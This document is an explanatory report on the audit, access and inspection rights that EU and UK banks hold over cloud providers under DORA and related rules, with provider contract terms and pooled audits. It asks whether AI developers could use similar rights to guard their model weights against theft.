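# Banks' audit and access rights over cloud providers as a model for AI developers

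## What is a right to audit a cloud provider, and why might an AI developer want one?

A right to audit a cloud provider is a contract term that lets a customer test the provider's controls, either directly or through an auditor the customer appoints. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing on its own machines. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. Most of their customers have no meaningful audit right, but banks in the European Union do, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them since 17 January 2025 to include one in the contracts that support their most important activities.

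AI developers are the companies that train the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They rent machines from many of the same cloud providers as banks do, and they keep their model weights on those machines. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. AI developers have no audit regime like the one for banks.

### Who controls what in a rented data center

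A company that runs software in its own building can send its own people to check the locks, the logs and the staff. If it rents servers from a cloud provider instead, it shares control with the provider. A server in a provider's data center usually runs a virtualization layer, which is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones that different customers can rent. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, Amazon runs everything from the virtualization layer and the operating system beneath it down to the physical security of the building. The customer manages its own applications and the operating system inside its virtual machine, including security patches, and sets the firewall rules.

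The division of responsibility between the provider and the customer depends on the service. A customer who rents bare virtual machines has a lot to configure. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions.

The customer's systems run on top of the provider's virtualization layer, which starts and stops the customer's machines and allocates their memory. In a conventional design, someone who controls that layer can in principle read that memory without the access appearing in the customer's logs. So even if a customer configures its own part perfectly, its security still depends on how the provider vets its engineers, secures its data centers and maintains software the customer doesn't control.

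Customers cannot inspect AWS's data centers in person, either. AWS keeps the locations strictly confidential and offers a digital tour instead of physical ones. It says that each data center hosts many customers, so a visit by one would expose all the others to a stranger's physical presence. This concern has some merit, because a building open to every customer's inspectors would be harder to guard. But the policy also prevents customers from checking for themselves how well the building is protected.

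### What an ordinary customer gets instead

Instead of allowing an audit by customers, a provider offers them certification reports, which it commissions from auditors. The most detailed kind in common use is the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, which an accounting firm prepares using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes how such an examination works. The provider's management writes a description of its system and asserts in writing that the description is accurate, that the controls in it were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout a stated period. The auditor tests the controls, gives an opinion on each of those assertions, and lists the tests and their results. The result is a Type 2 (often written Type II) report.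 A Type 1 report covers a single date and does not address whether the controls worked over time.

Two features of the method limit what a reader can learn from it. The auditor judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the provider met its own service commitments, so the provider partly sets the standard it is judged against. If the provider relies on a subcontractor, the provider's management may also choose the "carve-out" method, which excludes the subcontractor's controls from the examination.

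According to AWS's *SOC* page, Ernst & Young carries out Amazon's examinations. The SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, the only other category in the criteria. Each report covers twelve months, ending on 31 March or 30 September, and comes out about nine or ten weeks later. Customers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it, but AWS also publishes a public summary, SOC 3. Microsoft follows the same calendar for Azure, its cloud service.

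In mid-November, the newest AWS SOC 2 report covers a period that ended seven and a half months earlier. AWS issues its own monthly letter to cover the gap.

The other document customers commonly receive is a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard requires a company to assess its risks systematically, put controls in place against them, and maintain those controls through an ongoing management process. AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* page describes the company's certificate as covering its "security management process over a specified scope of services and data centers". EY CertifyPoint, a sister firm of Ernst & Young, issues the certificate. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year, according to *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, from the certification body NSF. It is evidence that a company has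 a sound process for managing its risks, but much weaker evidence about the state of any particular server.

An outside auditor's report has some value, because the auditor can inspect places that customers cannot, and one audit serves thousands of customers. But the provider chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and sets its scope. A customer who finds something odd in the report has no right to have the auditor investigate further.

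Customers can also see AWS's answers to standard security questionnaires written by industry groups. AWS fills in each questionnaire once and shows every customer the same answers. This saves both sides a lot of work, but the answers are self-reported.

In its standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS promises to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and not to access that content except to maintain or provide the service or to obey the law. Later clauses make these promises much weaker. AWS provides the service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. It accepts no liability for the value of a customer's content, and it caps total damages at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous twelve months. On these terms, an AI developer that lost its model weights through Amazon's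 fault could not claim for what the weights were worth. Large customers can negotiate, however, so an AI developer may well have better terms.

### Information, audit, access and inspection

People use "audit rights" loosely for several different things, and some contracts give a weak right the name of a strong one.

The weakest kind of right is a right to information, which lets the customer demand documents and answers. One half of the "Customer's Audit Rights" clause in Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* allows the customer to "conduct an audit" by reviewing Google's certificates and SOC reports. Despite the clause's heading, this is a right to information, because the customer is reading a report that Google commissioned from an auditor it appointed.

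A true audit right lets the customer or its auditor choose a control, ask for evidence that it works, test a sample and reach their own conclusion. The other half of the same clause provides for this, including inspections, but only "if required under Applicable Privacy Law". The customer and Google Cloud must then agree in advance on the audit's start date, scope and duration. Google Cloud may charge a fee based on its reasonable costs, and may reject an auditor whom it reasonably considers unqualified, not independent or a competitor.

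AWS (2025) takes a different approach in the terms for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that it runs inside the EU. The customer exercises its right to audit by instructing AWS to carry out the yearly audit that AWS already commissions, from auditors "at AWS's selection and expense". A customer that wants a different arrangement may ask for it in writing, and if AWS declines, the customer's remedy is to terminate the contract. Termination is a poor remedy for a customer whose whole business runs on AWS's machines, though it can work for a small customer that can move to another provider.

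Both clauses exist because of data protection law. Article 28 of the UK GDPR requires a company that processes personal data on another's behalf to supply the information that shows its compliance and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The EU's version has the same rule. Any customer therefore already has some legal claim to an audit, provided that the audit concerns personal data. The AWS terms define the data they cover as personal data. Because the right exists to protect the people whose details a company holds, it is a poor fit for model weights, and an AI developer would be unwise to rely on it for their security.

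An access right is a right to enter premises and to see systems, records and staff. It usually accompanies an audit right, but either can exist without the other. An auditor without access has to rely on the records the provider chooses to export, while someone with access but no right to test can only look at the equipment. Both rights are necessary for the part of the cloud that the provider alone controls, because a visit can show whether the doors lock, but only a test of the systems can show who can log in to the virtualization layer.

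A regulator's power to inspect comes from statute rather than a contract, so a provider cannot negotiate it away. In *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, proposed direct oversight of the providers on which many financial firms depend. Under the proposal, financial regulators could demand information from a provider, commission an independent expert (a "skilled person") to report on its services, interview its representatives and enter its premises under a warrant. As a last resort, they could prohibit it from serving financial firms. A customer cannot invoke such powers, because the regulator decides what to examine and when, and does so for the sake of the financial system as a whole.

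### What a stolen copy means

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they contain nearly everything an AI developer pays for in training. The weights sit on cloud providers' machines because training a frontier model and serving it to the public takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and AI developers rent most of theirs. A chip needs the weights, or a share of them, in its memory to run the model, so every data center that serves the model to users holds a copy. Encryption protects a copy in storage, but the chip has to compute on the decrypted numbers.

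Most of the safeguards around an AI model no longer apply once someone steals its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company adopted for its model Claude Opus 4, explains that a thief could bypass Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards by running the weights on outside machines. Those safeguards include separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. The developer could not see how the thief was using the model or cut off access by suspending an account. Because the original weights stay in place, the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no means of getting the copy back if it does.

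Anthropic lists six ways an attacker might reach its model weights. One is supply chain attacks, which include attacks on cloud infrastructure providers. Many of Anthropic's countermeasures apply to the part of the cloud that a customer can configure. It limits the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, so that copying out files as large as the weights would take a long time, and it requires a second person's approval before any employee gets access. For models hosted by partners, Anthropic requires equivalent controls on the partner's side, including protections against insiders and logs of who did what. Such a requirement is more useful to a company that can check whether it is met. Anthropic has reason to value outside checks, since it holds SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications and reports that outside audits of its early security design turned up important improvements.

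Banks use the same providers as AI developers, but HM Treasury was concerned about disruption rather than stolen model weights. As of 2020, more than 65% of UK financial firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure, and the failure of one could have stopped payments or trading at many firms at once. An outage can do great damage, but it ends when the service comes back. Banks also fear leaks of customer data. Like stolen weights, leaked data cannot be recalled, but a bank can at least reissue cards, change account details and compensate the people affected. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but they stay useful for longer to someone who wants help with a weapon, at least until a freely available model can give the same help.

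Banks' rights over cloud providers are an imperfect precedent for AI developers. They show that a hyperscaler can be made to let customers inspect it, but lawmakers designed them mainly to address the risk of service interruptions, and checking backup systems does not show who can copy a file. Banks also needed the law to get these rights. HM Treasury observed that gaps in information and power between financial firms and some providers may prevent the firms from getting adequate assurance through their contracts. These firms have large legal departments and a regulator behind them. AI developers have no equivalent law, so their ability to obtain similar rights depends on how much their business is worth to the providers. The case for granting those rights depends on whether an inspection would catch or deter the theft of weights without giving more people a way to access them.

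## What must a bank's cloud contract let it inspect?

Banks get their inspection rights from DORA, which limits what contracts they may sign for ICT (information and communication technology) services, including cloud computing. Article 30, whose text appears in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), lists the clauses those contracts must contain. The financial firm is responsible for obtaining them. A cloud provider that refuses the clauses does not break Article 30, but no EU bank can then lawfully sign with it, so a provider that wants the sector's business has to accept them.

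Article 28 of DORA, whose text appears in Hannes Snellman's *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, also keeps financial firms "fully responsible" at all times for meeting their obligations, even when another company runs their computer systems. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, had already taken this approach in its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017). A supervisor that audited a cloud provider and found a deficiency was to address it, if necessary, by imposing measures on the bank. DORA has since added direct EU oversight of the largest providers, but the contract clauses still operate through the bank.

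The EBA's 2017 consultation gives some idea of how banks fared without a firm rule. One *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* called traditional audit rights "a major obstacle in practice" because cloud providers "strongly push back" against them. Another response said these rights were usually the hardest part of the negotiation and were absent from standard terms. Neither respondent asked for stronger rights, though. The first wanted regulators to look at banks' internal governance instead, and the second welcomed being allowed to rely on certifications and pooled audits, in which several customers share one audit.

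In that negotiation, the provider knows that a bank can give up an optional audit right in return for a lower price. A binding rule removes this option because the bank may not sign without the right. Shortly before the EBA's next set of guidelines took effect in 2019, a commentator quoted in Computer Weekly said that the big providers had accepted terms on audit information, regulator access and termination because so many regulated clients had pushed back that "they couldn't afford not to".

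That remark concerns what providers agreed to sign. Financial firms often have difficulty enforcing access and audit rights even when their contracts contain them, according to recital 28 of DORA (the recitals are the explanatory statements ahead of its articles).

### From guidance to binding law

The audit right predates the cloud business. EU banking supervisors included it in their general outsourcing guidelines in 2006, but countries applied those guidelines unevenly. When the EBA surveyed 24 national frameworks in 2015, about half had adopted the guidelines in full, and about half had rules specific to cloud computing. The EBA also found that uncertainty about what supervisors expected was keeping banks from using cloud services. Its 2017 recommendations were therefore meant to make cloud outsourcing easier as well as safer.

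The European Banking Authority's cloud outsourcing recommendations, which applied from July 2018, describe physical access in more detail than DORA does. The contract had to give the bank, its statutory auditor and any third party it appointed full access to the provider's head offices and operations centers, including the "devices, systems, networks and data" used for the service. It also had to give them "unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing" for the outsourced services only. The bank's supervisor needed the same rights. Visits required reasonable notice, except in an emergency.

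These were recommendations. Banks and supervisors had to make every effort to comply, but a national supervisor could decline and give its reasons.

The EBA replaced its cloud recommendations with broader outsourcing guidelines, EBA/GL/2019/02, from 30 September 2019 (Better Regulation, 2019). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, contracts for critical or important functions had to provide "full access to all relevant business premises" and unrestricted inspection and audit. Banks had until December 2021 to update their existing contracts. Pinsent Masons expected some resistance from providers, but thought banks could comply while still giving providers some reassurance about the scope of these rights. The EBA had turned down requests to write standard clauses, so each bank had to negotiate its own wording. Under paragraph 110 of the guidelines, supervisors were to satisfy themselves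 that the contract obliged the provider to grant audit and access rights (Better Regulation, 2019).

DORA turned this guidance into a regulation that binds firms directly in every member state. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* explains that the two overlapped for a while because the 2019 guidelines also covered ICT services. In July 2025 the EBA (2025) began consulting on a revision limited to non-ICT services. It published the final version, EBA/GL/2026/09, on 18 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). As of 1 October the new guidelines had no effective date. The old ones remain in place until the new ones have a date, and banks will then have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line.

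DORA is the relevant text for a cloud contract. The 2019 guidelines matter mainly for other kinds of outsourcing, such as cash handling. Where an arrangement combines ICT with other services, the 2025 draft left the bank to judge whether the ICT part was material to the service, and Morrison Foerster expects firms to find that judgment difficult.

### What DORA requires in every ICT contract

Article 30(2) applies to all of a financial firm's ICT contracts. The contract has to describe the services and state whether the provider may subcontract any that support a critical or important function. It has to name the countries or regions where the provider will run the service and store the data, and require the provider to give notice before changing them. It must also cover data protection, service levels, termination, staff training, and the return of data if the provider fails or the contract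 ends. If an incident affects the service, the provider has to help, free of charge or at a price fixed in advance.

None of this gives the bank a right to audit. The closest provision requires the provider to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisors and with the authorities that would wind the bank down if it failed. A bank that uses a cloud service for its staff canteen menu, for example, can sign the contract without any right to inspect the provider.

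### What it adds for critical or important functions

Article 30(3) of DORA provides the audit right for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning an activity, such as payments, whose failure would materially harm the financial firm. The bank itself decides whether a service qualifies before it signs the contract, and it must tell its supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a qualifying service.

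Point (e) of that paragraph gives the bank a right to monitor the provider's performance continuously, and breaks it down into four parts:

- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, for a third party it appoints and for its supervisor, together with a right to copy relevant documents on site;
- a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if other clients' rights are affected;
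- a duty on the provider to cooperate fully during on-site inspections and audits;
- a duty to give details of the scope, procedures and frequency of the inspections.

The word "unrestricted" has some effect, because the same clause forbids other contract terms or "implementation policies" from impeding or limiting the right in practice. A provider's policy against data center visits, such as the AWS policy, cannot override the right on its own, and neither can a clause in an annex that the provider updates.

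The right to copy is narrower and loosely drafted. It applies to relevant documentation "if they are critical to the operations" of the provider, where "they" presumably means the documents. On that reading, a bank could copy the provider's access control procedures but perhaps not the minutes of a meeting about them.

The main concession to providers is alternative assurance, which can replace direct inspection when, for example, a test of shared equipment could disrupt another customer's systems or expose its data. The EBA's 2017 version called for alternatives that gave "a similar level of assurance". DORA sets no such minimum, but the bank and provider must agree on the substitute. DORA has no rule for a deadlock. The bank's original right probably stands until they agree, because that right is the starting point and the substitute needs the bank's consent.

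The duty to give details of an audit is not expressly assigned to anyone. It makes most sense as a duty on the bank, which plans the audit, so the provider will normally know about the audit in advance. Advance notice matters little when checking whether backup generators work, but it matters more when checking whether an employee has been reading customers' memory, because that employee might hear about the audit too.

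Article 30(3) also requires the provider to maintain security measures that suit the bank's regulatory obligations, and to report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service. The provider must take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. These tests can reveal weaknesses that an audit checklist misses.

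Very small firms (microenterprises) may agree to delegate their rights to an independent third party whom the provider appoints, and can ask that party for information at any time. This is weaker than holding the rights directly. It resembles the certification report that ordinary cloud customers get, except that the firm can put its own questions to the auditor.

### How often a bank audits, and what it can do about the findings

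Under Article 28(6) of DORA, the bank decides in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and which areas to cover, and DORA sets no fixed interval. The bank has to follow commonly accepted audit standards. If the service is technically complex, it also has to verify that its auditors have the necessary skills, whether they are its own staff, an outside firm or a pool of auditors. This requirement is likely to disqualify many bank auditors from auditing a large cloud provider's virtualization layer.

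Articles 28 and 30 do not let a bank order a provider to repair a security weakness that an audit finds. The contract must define service levels precisely enough for the bank to seek corrective action when the provider misses them, but a weakness such as poor control over administrators' accounts may never cause the provider to miss one. Apart from any remedies it has negotiated, the bank's main sanction is to end the contract.

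Article 28(7) requires that the bank be able to terminate in four situations:

- The provider has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- Monitoring has revealed circumstances that could alter how the provider performs the service.
- There is evidence of weaknesses in the provider's ICT risk management, particularly in how it protects the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability of data.
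- The supervisor can no longer supervise the bank effectively because of the arrangement.

The third ground is unusually useful because it lets the bank leave over a proven weakness before anyone has exploited it. But the right to terminate is of little use to a bank with no workable alternative. DORA therefore requires a tested exit plan for services that support critical or important functions, and a transition period in the contract during which the provider keeps the service running. Before signing, the bank must also consider whether it could easily replace the provider, but DORA does not forbid it to use one that would be hard to replace.

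### When a certification report is enough

A bank can audit its cloud provider using its own internal auditors or an outside firm. Where appropriate, it can also join other customers in a pooled audit or pooled penetration test, or use certifications and audit reports that the provider supplies. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, secondary legislation under DORA, sets out these methods, and Advisera's *Contractual clauses* reproduces the article.

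This regulation, too, binds the customer. It prescribes what a bank's written policy on ICT contracts must say, and the policy may allow reliance on certifications and provider-supplied reports only where the bank:

- is satisfied with the provider's audit plan;
- ensures that the report covers the systems and key controls that the bank itself has identified;
- assesses the content thoroughly on an ongoing basis and checks that it is not out of date;
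- ensures that future versions will still cover the key systems and controls;
- is satisfied that the auditor is up to the job;
- is satisfied that the work follows widely recognized standards and tests whether the key controls operate effectively;
- has a contractual right to request changes to the report's scope, at a reasonable frequency;
- keeps a contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its own discretion.

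Even then, the bank may not "over time rely solely" on such material. The regulation sets no time limit, so the bank, and ultimately its supervisor, must judge how long it can rely on reports alone.

Several of these conditions address known weaknesses of certification reports. A SOC 2 report that excludes a subcontractor's controls may fail the coverage condition if the bank has identified those controls as key. A Type 1 report would not meet the condition on testing whether controls operate effectively, and an ISO 27001 certificate alone probably would not either. The regulation still lets the provider choose and pay the auditor, as long as the bank is satisfied with the auditor's aptitude.

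### How supervisors have answered disputed points

Financial firms have asked the European supervisory authorities how far a provider can narrow these rights. The authorities publish their answers, which are not legally binding, but a bank can use them to judge what its supervisor is likely to accept.

In *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) allows a contract to cap the number of audits, for example at one a year, if the financial firm has truly agreed to the cap and the provider has not imposed it. The cap must not stop the firm from auditing according to risk or from carrying out an extra audit when it finds one necessary, for instance because it doubts that the provider is performing the contract properly. An agreed cap may be hard to tell from an imposed one when a regional bank contracts with a hyperscaler.

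In *DORA 252* (2025), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) considered whether financial firms that use a technology provider, and together own all of it, could appoint one auditor through the provider's general meeting instead of conducting individual audits. EIOPA accepted pooled audits but rejected the idea that a group decision relieves each firm of responsibility. Each firm's management body is still responsible for the choice of auditor and for the frequency, scope and methods of the audit. Each firm must also keep the right to request changes to the audit clauses, and to run its own audit if it thinks that would serve compliance better.

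In the third case, a mobile network operator that also sold security and IT services questioned whether DORA's contract terms applied to it, given its status as a critical or essential entity under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA's *3501* (2026) says that a provider's NIS2 status has no bearing on DORA's Articles 28 to 30, so the financial firm must still get the clauses. A provider therefore can't refuse its customers' audits on the grounds that another authority regulates it, and the same would apply to a hyperscaler that raised this objection.

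### How the rights pass down the subcontracting chain

A cloud provider relies on its own suppliers. It may lease a building from a data center company or buy a software component that another firm operates, so a bank that could inspect only the provider would miss part of the system. DORA's Article 29 therefore requires a bank to assess, before it signs, whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would impair its ability to monitor the service.

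The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets the detailed rules for services that support critical or important functions. It entered into force on 22 July 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA*, 2025). Before a bank permits subcontracting, Article 3 requires it to check, among other conditions, that the subcontractor grants the bank and its supervisors the same contractual rights of access and inspection as the provider does (copy from Springlex, 2025).

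Under Article 4, the bank's contract with the provider must specify that subcontractors will grant the same access, inspection and audit rights as those in Article 30(3)(e), and that the provider's contracts with them will set security standards (Springlex, 2025). Linklaters' *The missing DORA technical standard on subcontracting is found* notes that the bank's contract must also make the provider responsible for its subcontractors' services.

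Banks have also gained some control over changes of subcontractor. Under the EBA's 2017 recommendations, a provider had to announce significant changes in advance but did not need the bank's consent, because the EBA thought requiring it would be too burdensome. The bank could terminate the contract if the change made the service riskier. Under the 2025 rules, according to Jones Day's *Uniform Standards for ICT Subcontracting in EU Financial Sector* (2025), the bank can also object to a material change, and it can terminate if the risks become unmanageable. A large cloud provider is unlikely to redesign its supply chain because one bank objects, so an objection may be useful mainly because it gives the bank time to prepare its exit.

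A bank usually has no contract with a subcontractor, so it has a right to inspect one only if every company in the chain has written that right into the next contract down. This matters in cloud computing because many banks buy software from a smaller company that rents its machines from a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler is then the subcontractor, and the smaller company has to obtain the inspection right on the bank's behalf. An AI developer that sells a model to a bank for an important function could be in the same position as the smaller company. It would have a good argument for asking the hyperscaler to accept the clause, since it could not make the sale without it.

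### The UK's expectations of firms

UK banks have separate but similar rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its supervisory statement SS2/21 in March 2021, according to Slaughter and May's *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. It applies to UK banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms, and to UK branches of overseas banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. *SS2/21* sets out how the PRA expects firms to comply with its outsourcing requirements, so like the EU rules it puts pressure on the bank, as the customer. Its chapter on *Access, audit, and information rights* covers access to the provider's security processes, its company and financial information, and its premises, staff and external auditors. In the version dated March 2022, the PRA also warns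 that negotiating these rights is not enough and that they "must also be used when appropriate". The PRA had revised the statement by April 2026, so details may have changed.

### An example: payments on a rented cloud

Suppose an EU bank wants to run its payment system on virtual machines rented from a large cloud provider, which leases one of the data centers from a property company. The bank classifies payments as a critical or important function, informs its supervisor, and negotiates a contract that complies with DORA. It can then demand the following.

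| What the bank may demand | From whom | What the provider may offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the service and data, with notice before any move | The hyperscaler | Nothing |
| Help when an incident affects the service | The hyperscaler | Nothing, though it may charge a price fixed in advance |
| Evidence that controls work | The hyperscaler | Certification reports, if they meet the eight conditions and are not the bank's only evidence over time |
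| An audit of systems and records | The hyperscaler | A pooled audit, if the bank finds it appropriate, or another form of assurance that the bank agrees to, if the audit would affect other clients |
| A visit to the leased data center | The property company, under rights that the hyperscaler must secure | Another form of assurance, on the same terms |
| Participation in a threat-led penetration test | The hyperscaler | A pooled test, where appropriate |
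| Notice of material changes of subcontractor | The hyperscaler | Nothing |

A bank may want to know which of its cloud provider's employees can log in to the virtualization layer beneath its payment system. It would probably start with the provider's latest SOC 2 report. If the report describes the login controls in general but the auditor took no samples from the region where the payments run, the bank can ask for a wider scope in the next report, which may be a year away.

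If the bank does not want to wait, it can use its own audit right. It might ask for a list of the accounts with administrator access, choose a sample, and check who approved each one and when its holder last used it. If the hyperscaler objects that the logs also contain other customers' details, the two sides could agree that a hyperscaler employee will run the searches while the bank's auditor watches, with the other customers' names hidden. The auditor would still choose the sample. If the hyperscaler offered only a letter stating that its controls are sound, the bank would be entitled to refuse, because its auditor could not test the controls by reading a letter.

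Suppose the audit finds forty accounts belonging to former employees. The bank can report them and ask the cloud provider to close them, which a sensible provider would do within the day. If the provider refused, the bank could treat the accounts as evidence of weak risk management and terminate the contract, though for a payment system this might mean a long and expensive migration. The bank's supervisor could meanwhile require it to reduce the risk, for example by moving the most sensitive processing elsewhere.

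## How do banks use these rights, alone and in groups, and with what results?

A bank that audits its cloud provider must follow the procedure in the provider's financial-services addendum, a supplement to the standard contract that contains the clauses DORA requires. The addendum also settles practical matters that DORA leaves open, such as how much notice the bank gives and who pays for the provider's time. Some banks audit alone, while others join a group that audits the provider on behalf of all members. There is little public evidence about the results because the findings are confidential and the best statistics cover all outsourcing, not just cloud services.

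### What the providers' terms prescribe

CDW's *Digital Operational Resilience Act ("DORA") Variation* (2025), a contract document from a company that resells Microsoft's services, reproduces Microsoft's Financial Services Amendment and its DORA Addendum. The Amendment gives the bank "unrestricted rights of inspection and auditing" and full access to the relevant premises, systems, networks, data and staff, and to Microsoft's external auditors. An audit then proceeds as follows:

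1. The bank gives "reasonable advance written notice", and the two sides agree on a date, time and place.
2. If the bank is sending an outside auditor, it confirms in writing that the auditor may act for it.
3. The bank approves a statement of work, which includes Microsoft's charges.
4. Microsoft assigns qualified employees to help. The auditors follow its security policies and avoid unnecessary disruption, and the two sides try to share information online where they can.

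If a provider must agree to an audit's date, it could delay the audit for months. Microsoft promises not to withhold or delay its agreement unreasonably, to accept short notice in an emergency, and not to use scheduling to jeopardize the audit's purpose. Without such promises, a clause requiring the provider's agreement might well break DORA's rule that other contract terms must not impede the audit right.

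Microsoft charges the bank $4,000 a day for each employee who works on the audit, plus travel. It does not charge for administrative work such as escorting visitors or copying documents. An audit that occupied five Microsoft specialists for ten days would cost $200,000, before travel and the cost of the bank's own auditors. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small one might rely on the SOC 2 report instead. Article 30 of DORA has no provision on audit fees, so a bank that objected would have to argue that the fee was high enough to impede its right to audit. When a supervisor carries out the examination, each side pays its own costs.

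When an audit would harm other customers' rights, Microsoft's terms are slightly better for the bank than DORA. DORA sets no minimum quality for whatever replaces the audit, whereas Microsoft agrees to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to find a substitute that gives "a similar level of assurance".

The confidentiality clause is more restrictive. Everything Microsoft supplies for an audit is Microsoft's confidential information. The bank may show it to its auditors, consultants and regulators, but needs written consent to share sensitive items that Microsoft designates, even under a confidentiality agreement. A bank that discovered a weakness would probably need Microsoft's permission to tell another bank about it. Banks that want to share findings therefore have to arrange this with the provider beforehand.

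Google Cloud's *EU* is a commentary on the company's contract for financial firms that goes through Article 30 of DORA clause by clause. Google says the contract does not limit customers to "a fixed number of audits or a pre-defined scope". It asks for "reasonable notice" so that it can have the right experts available and protect other customers. For threat-led penetration tests, Google offers only a pooled test by an external tester that it engages. DORA permits pooled tests, but under this arrangement a bank could not have its own testers attack Google's systems.

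Amazon also has a DORA addendum, but eligible customers have to ask their account contact for it, according to AWS's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* page. An undated set of older-style terms is public because FIS, which sells software to banks, passes them on to its own clients. FIS's *AWS Terms* cover visits by a client's regulator and are much narrower than Microsoft's terms. The regulator may visit only if it has no other way to assess the client's compliance. It must normally give at least 16 business days' notice and name its visitors at least 12 business days ahead. AWS can refuse anyone it has reason to believe may pose a risk.

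| | DORA, Article 30 | Microsoft, in the copy from CDW | Google Cloud's commentary | AWS terms from FIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No period set | "Reasonable", and shorter in an emergency | "Reasonable" | 16 business days, or less if the regulator directs |
| Who may audit or visit | The bank, its appointee and its supervisor | The same | The same | At most two representatives of the regulator |
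| What they may examine | "Unrestricted" access, inspection and audit | Relevant premises, systems, data and staff | A scope that the bank chooses | Physical security and environmental controls |
| Who pays the provider | Not addressed | The bank, at $4,000 per employee per day | Not addressed | The client, for whatever AWS charges |
| If other customers are affected | The two sides may agree on other assurance | A substitute with "a similar level of assurance" | The two sides may agree on other assurance | The regulator may not see information related to them |

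The AWS terms would not satisfy DORA for a service that supports a critical or important function. They allow two people to observe only locks and cooling equipment, so the visitors cannot find out who has administrator access, and the bank's own auditors cannot come. Amazon's DORA addendum presumably goes further, since EU banks could not lawfully sign it otherwise. The FIS version of the terms is still useful evidence of what Amazon offered some customers through a reseller when it wrote the terms with a regulator's visit in mind.

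### A pooled audit from start to finish

The best-documented group of banks that audits cloud providers together is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG). In a post about the group's 2024 audit, AWS describes CCAG as a non-profit association of regulated financial institutions across Europe with "a growing number" of members, but gives no figure. AWS and Google have both published accounts of CCAG audits, which together describe most of the process.

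Banks that audit a cloud provider as a group can use only the rights they have under their own contracts, and each bank's management stays responsible for the audit. The members have to divide the cost and decide who leads. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, encourages joint audits with rotating leadership and qualified technical experts, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025). Rotation spreads the work and stops one large bank from setting the agenda every year.

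Next, the group agrees on what to test. The CCAG takes its controls from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote for cloud services in general. With a shared catalogue, fifty banks don't have to negotiate separate lists of questions, and auditors can compare results from year to year. The catalogue doesn't specify which of the provider's services to examine. In 2024 the group examined selected AWS services and company-wide controls. A member that relied heavily on a service outside the selection would need other evidence for it.

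AWS ran education sessions as part of the preparation for the 2023 audit, according to AWS News' *AWS completes CCAG 2023 community audit for financial services customers in Europe* (2024). Bank auditors probably need these sessions, because a hyperscaler builds much of its own software and an outsider wouldn't know where to look. But the auditors then learn how the system works from the company they are about to audit, so the ECB's call for independent technical expertise makes sense.

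CCAG audits use auditors from the member institutions. Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit* describes a different approach for London banks, a pooled audit of a major cloud provider that the accounting firm Grant Thornton developed with the WCIT, a City of London association of technology professionals. An accounting firm can employ specialists who do this work all year, but bank auditors know better what would hurt a bank, and they aren't hoping to sell the provider other services.

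The fieldwork has ranged from fully remote to fully on site. The CCAG's 2020 audit of Google was the first it conducted entirely remotely, and it took about six months. Christina Hepp, an audit executive at Commerzbank, told Google Cloud that the auditors had checked documents, reviewed samples and interviewed experts, and that Google had given them extensive insight into its processes and live systems. The 2023 audit of AWS combined remote and on-site work. The 2024 AWS program ran from February to December, with all fieldwork done on site at two AWS locations in Europe and North America. AWS does not specify whether either was a data center. It also does not say how many auditors took part or how many days they worked, so the eleven months may include long gaps.

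The 2024 audit covered several matters that affect who can reach a customer's data. The auditors assessed how AWS restricts access, manages privileged users (those with special powers over a system), detects and investigates security incidents, and controls changes to its software. They also looked at how it supervises suppliers and handles staff from hiring to departure.

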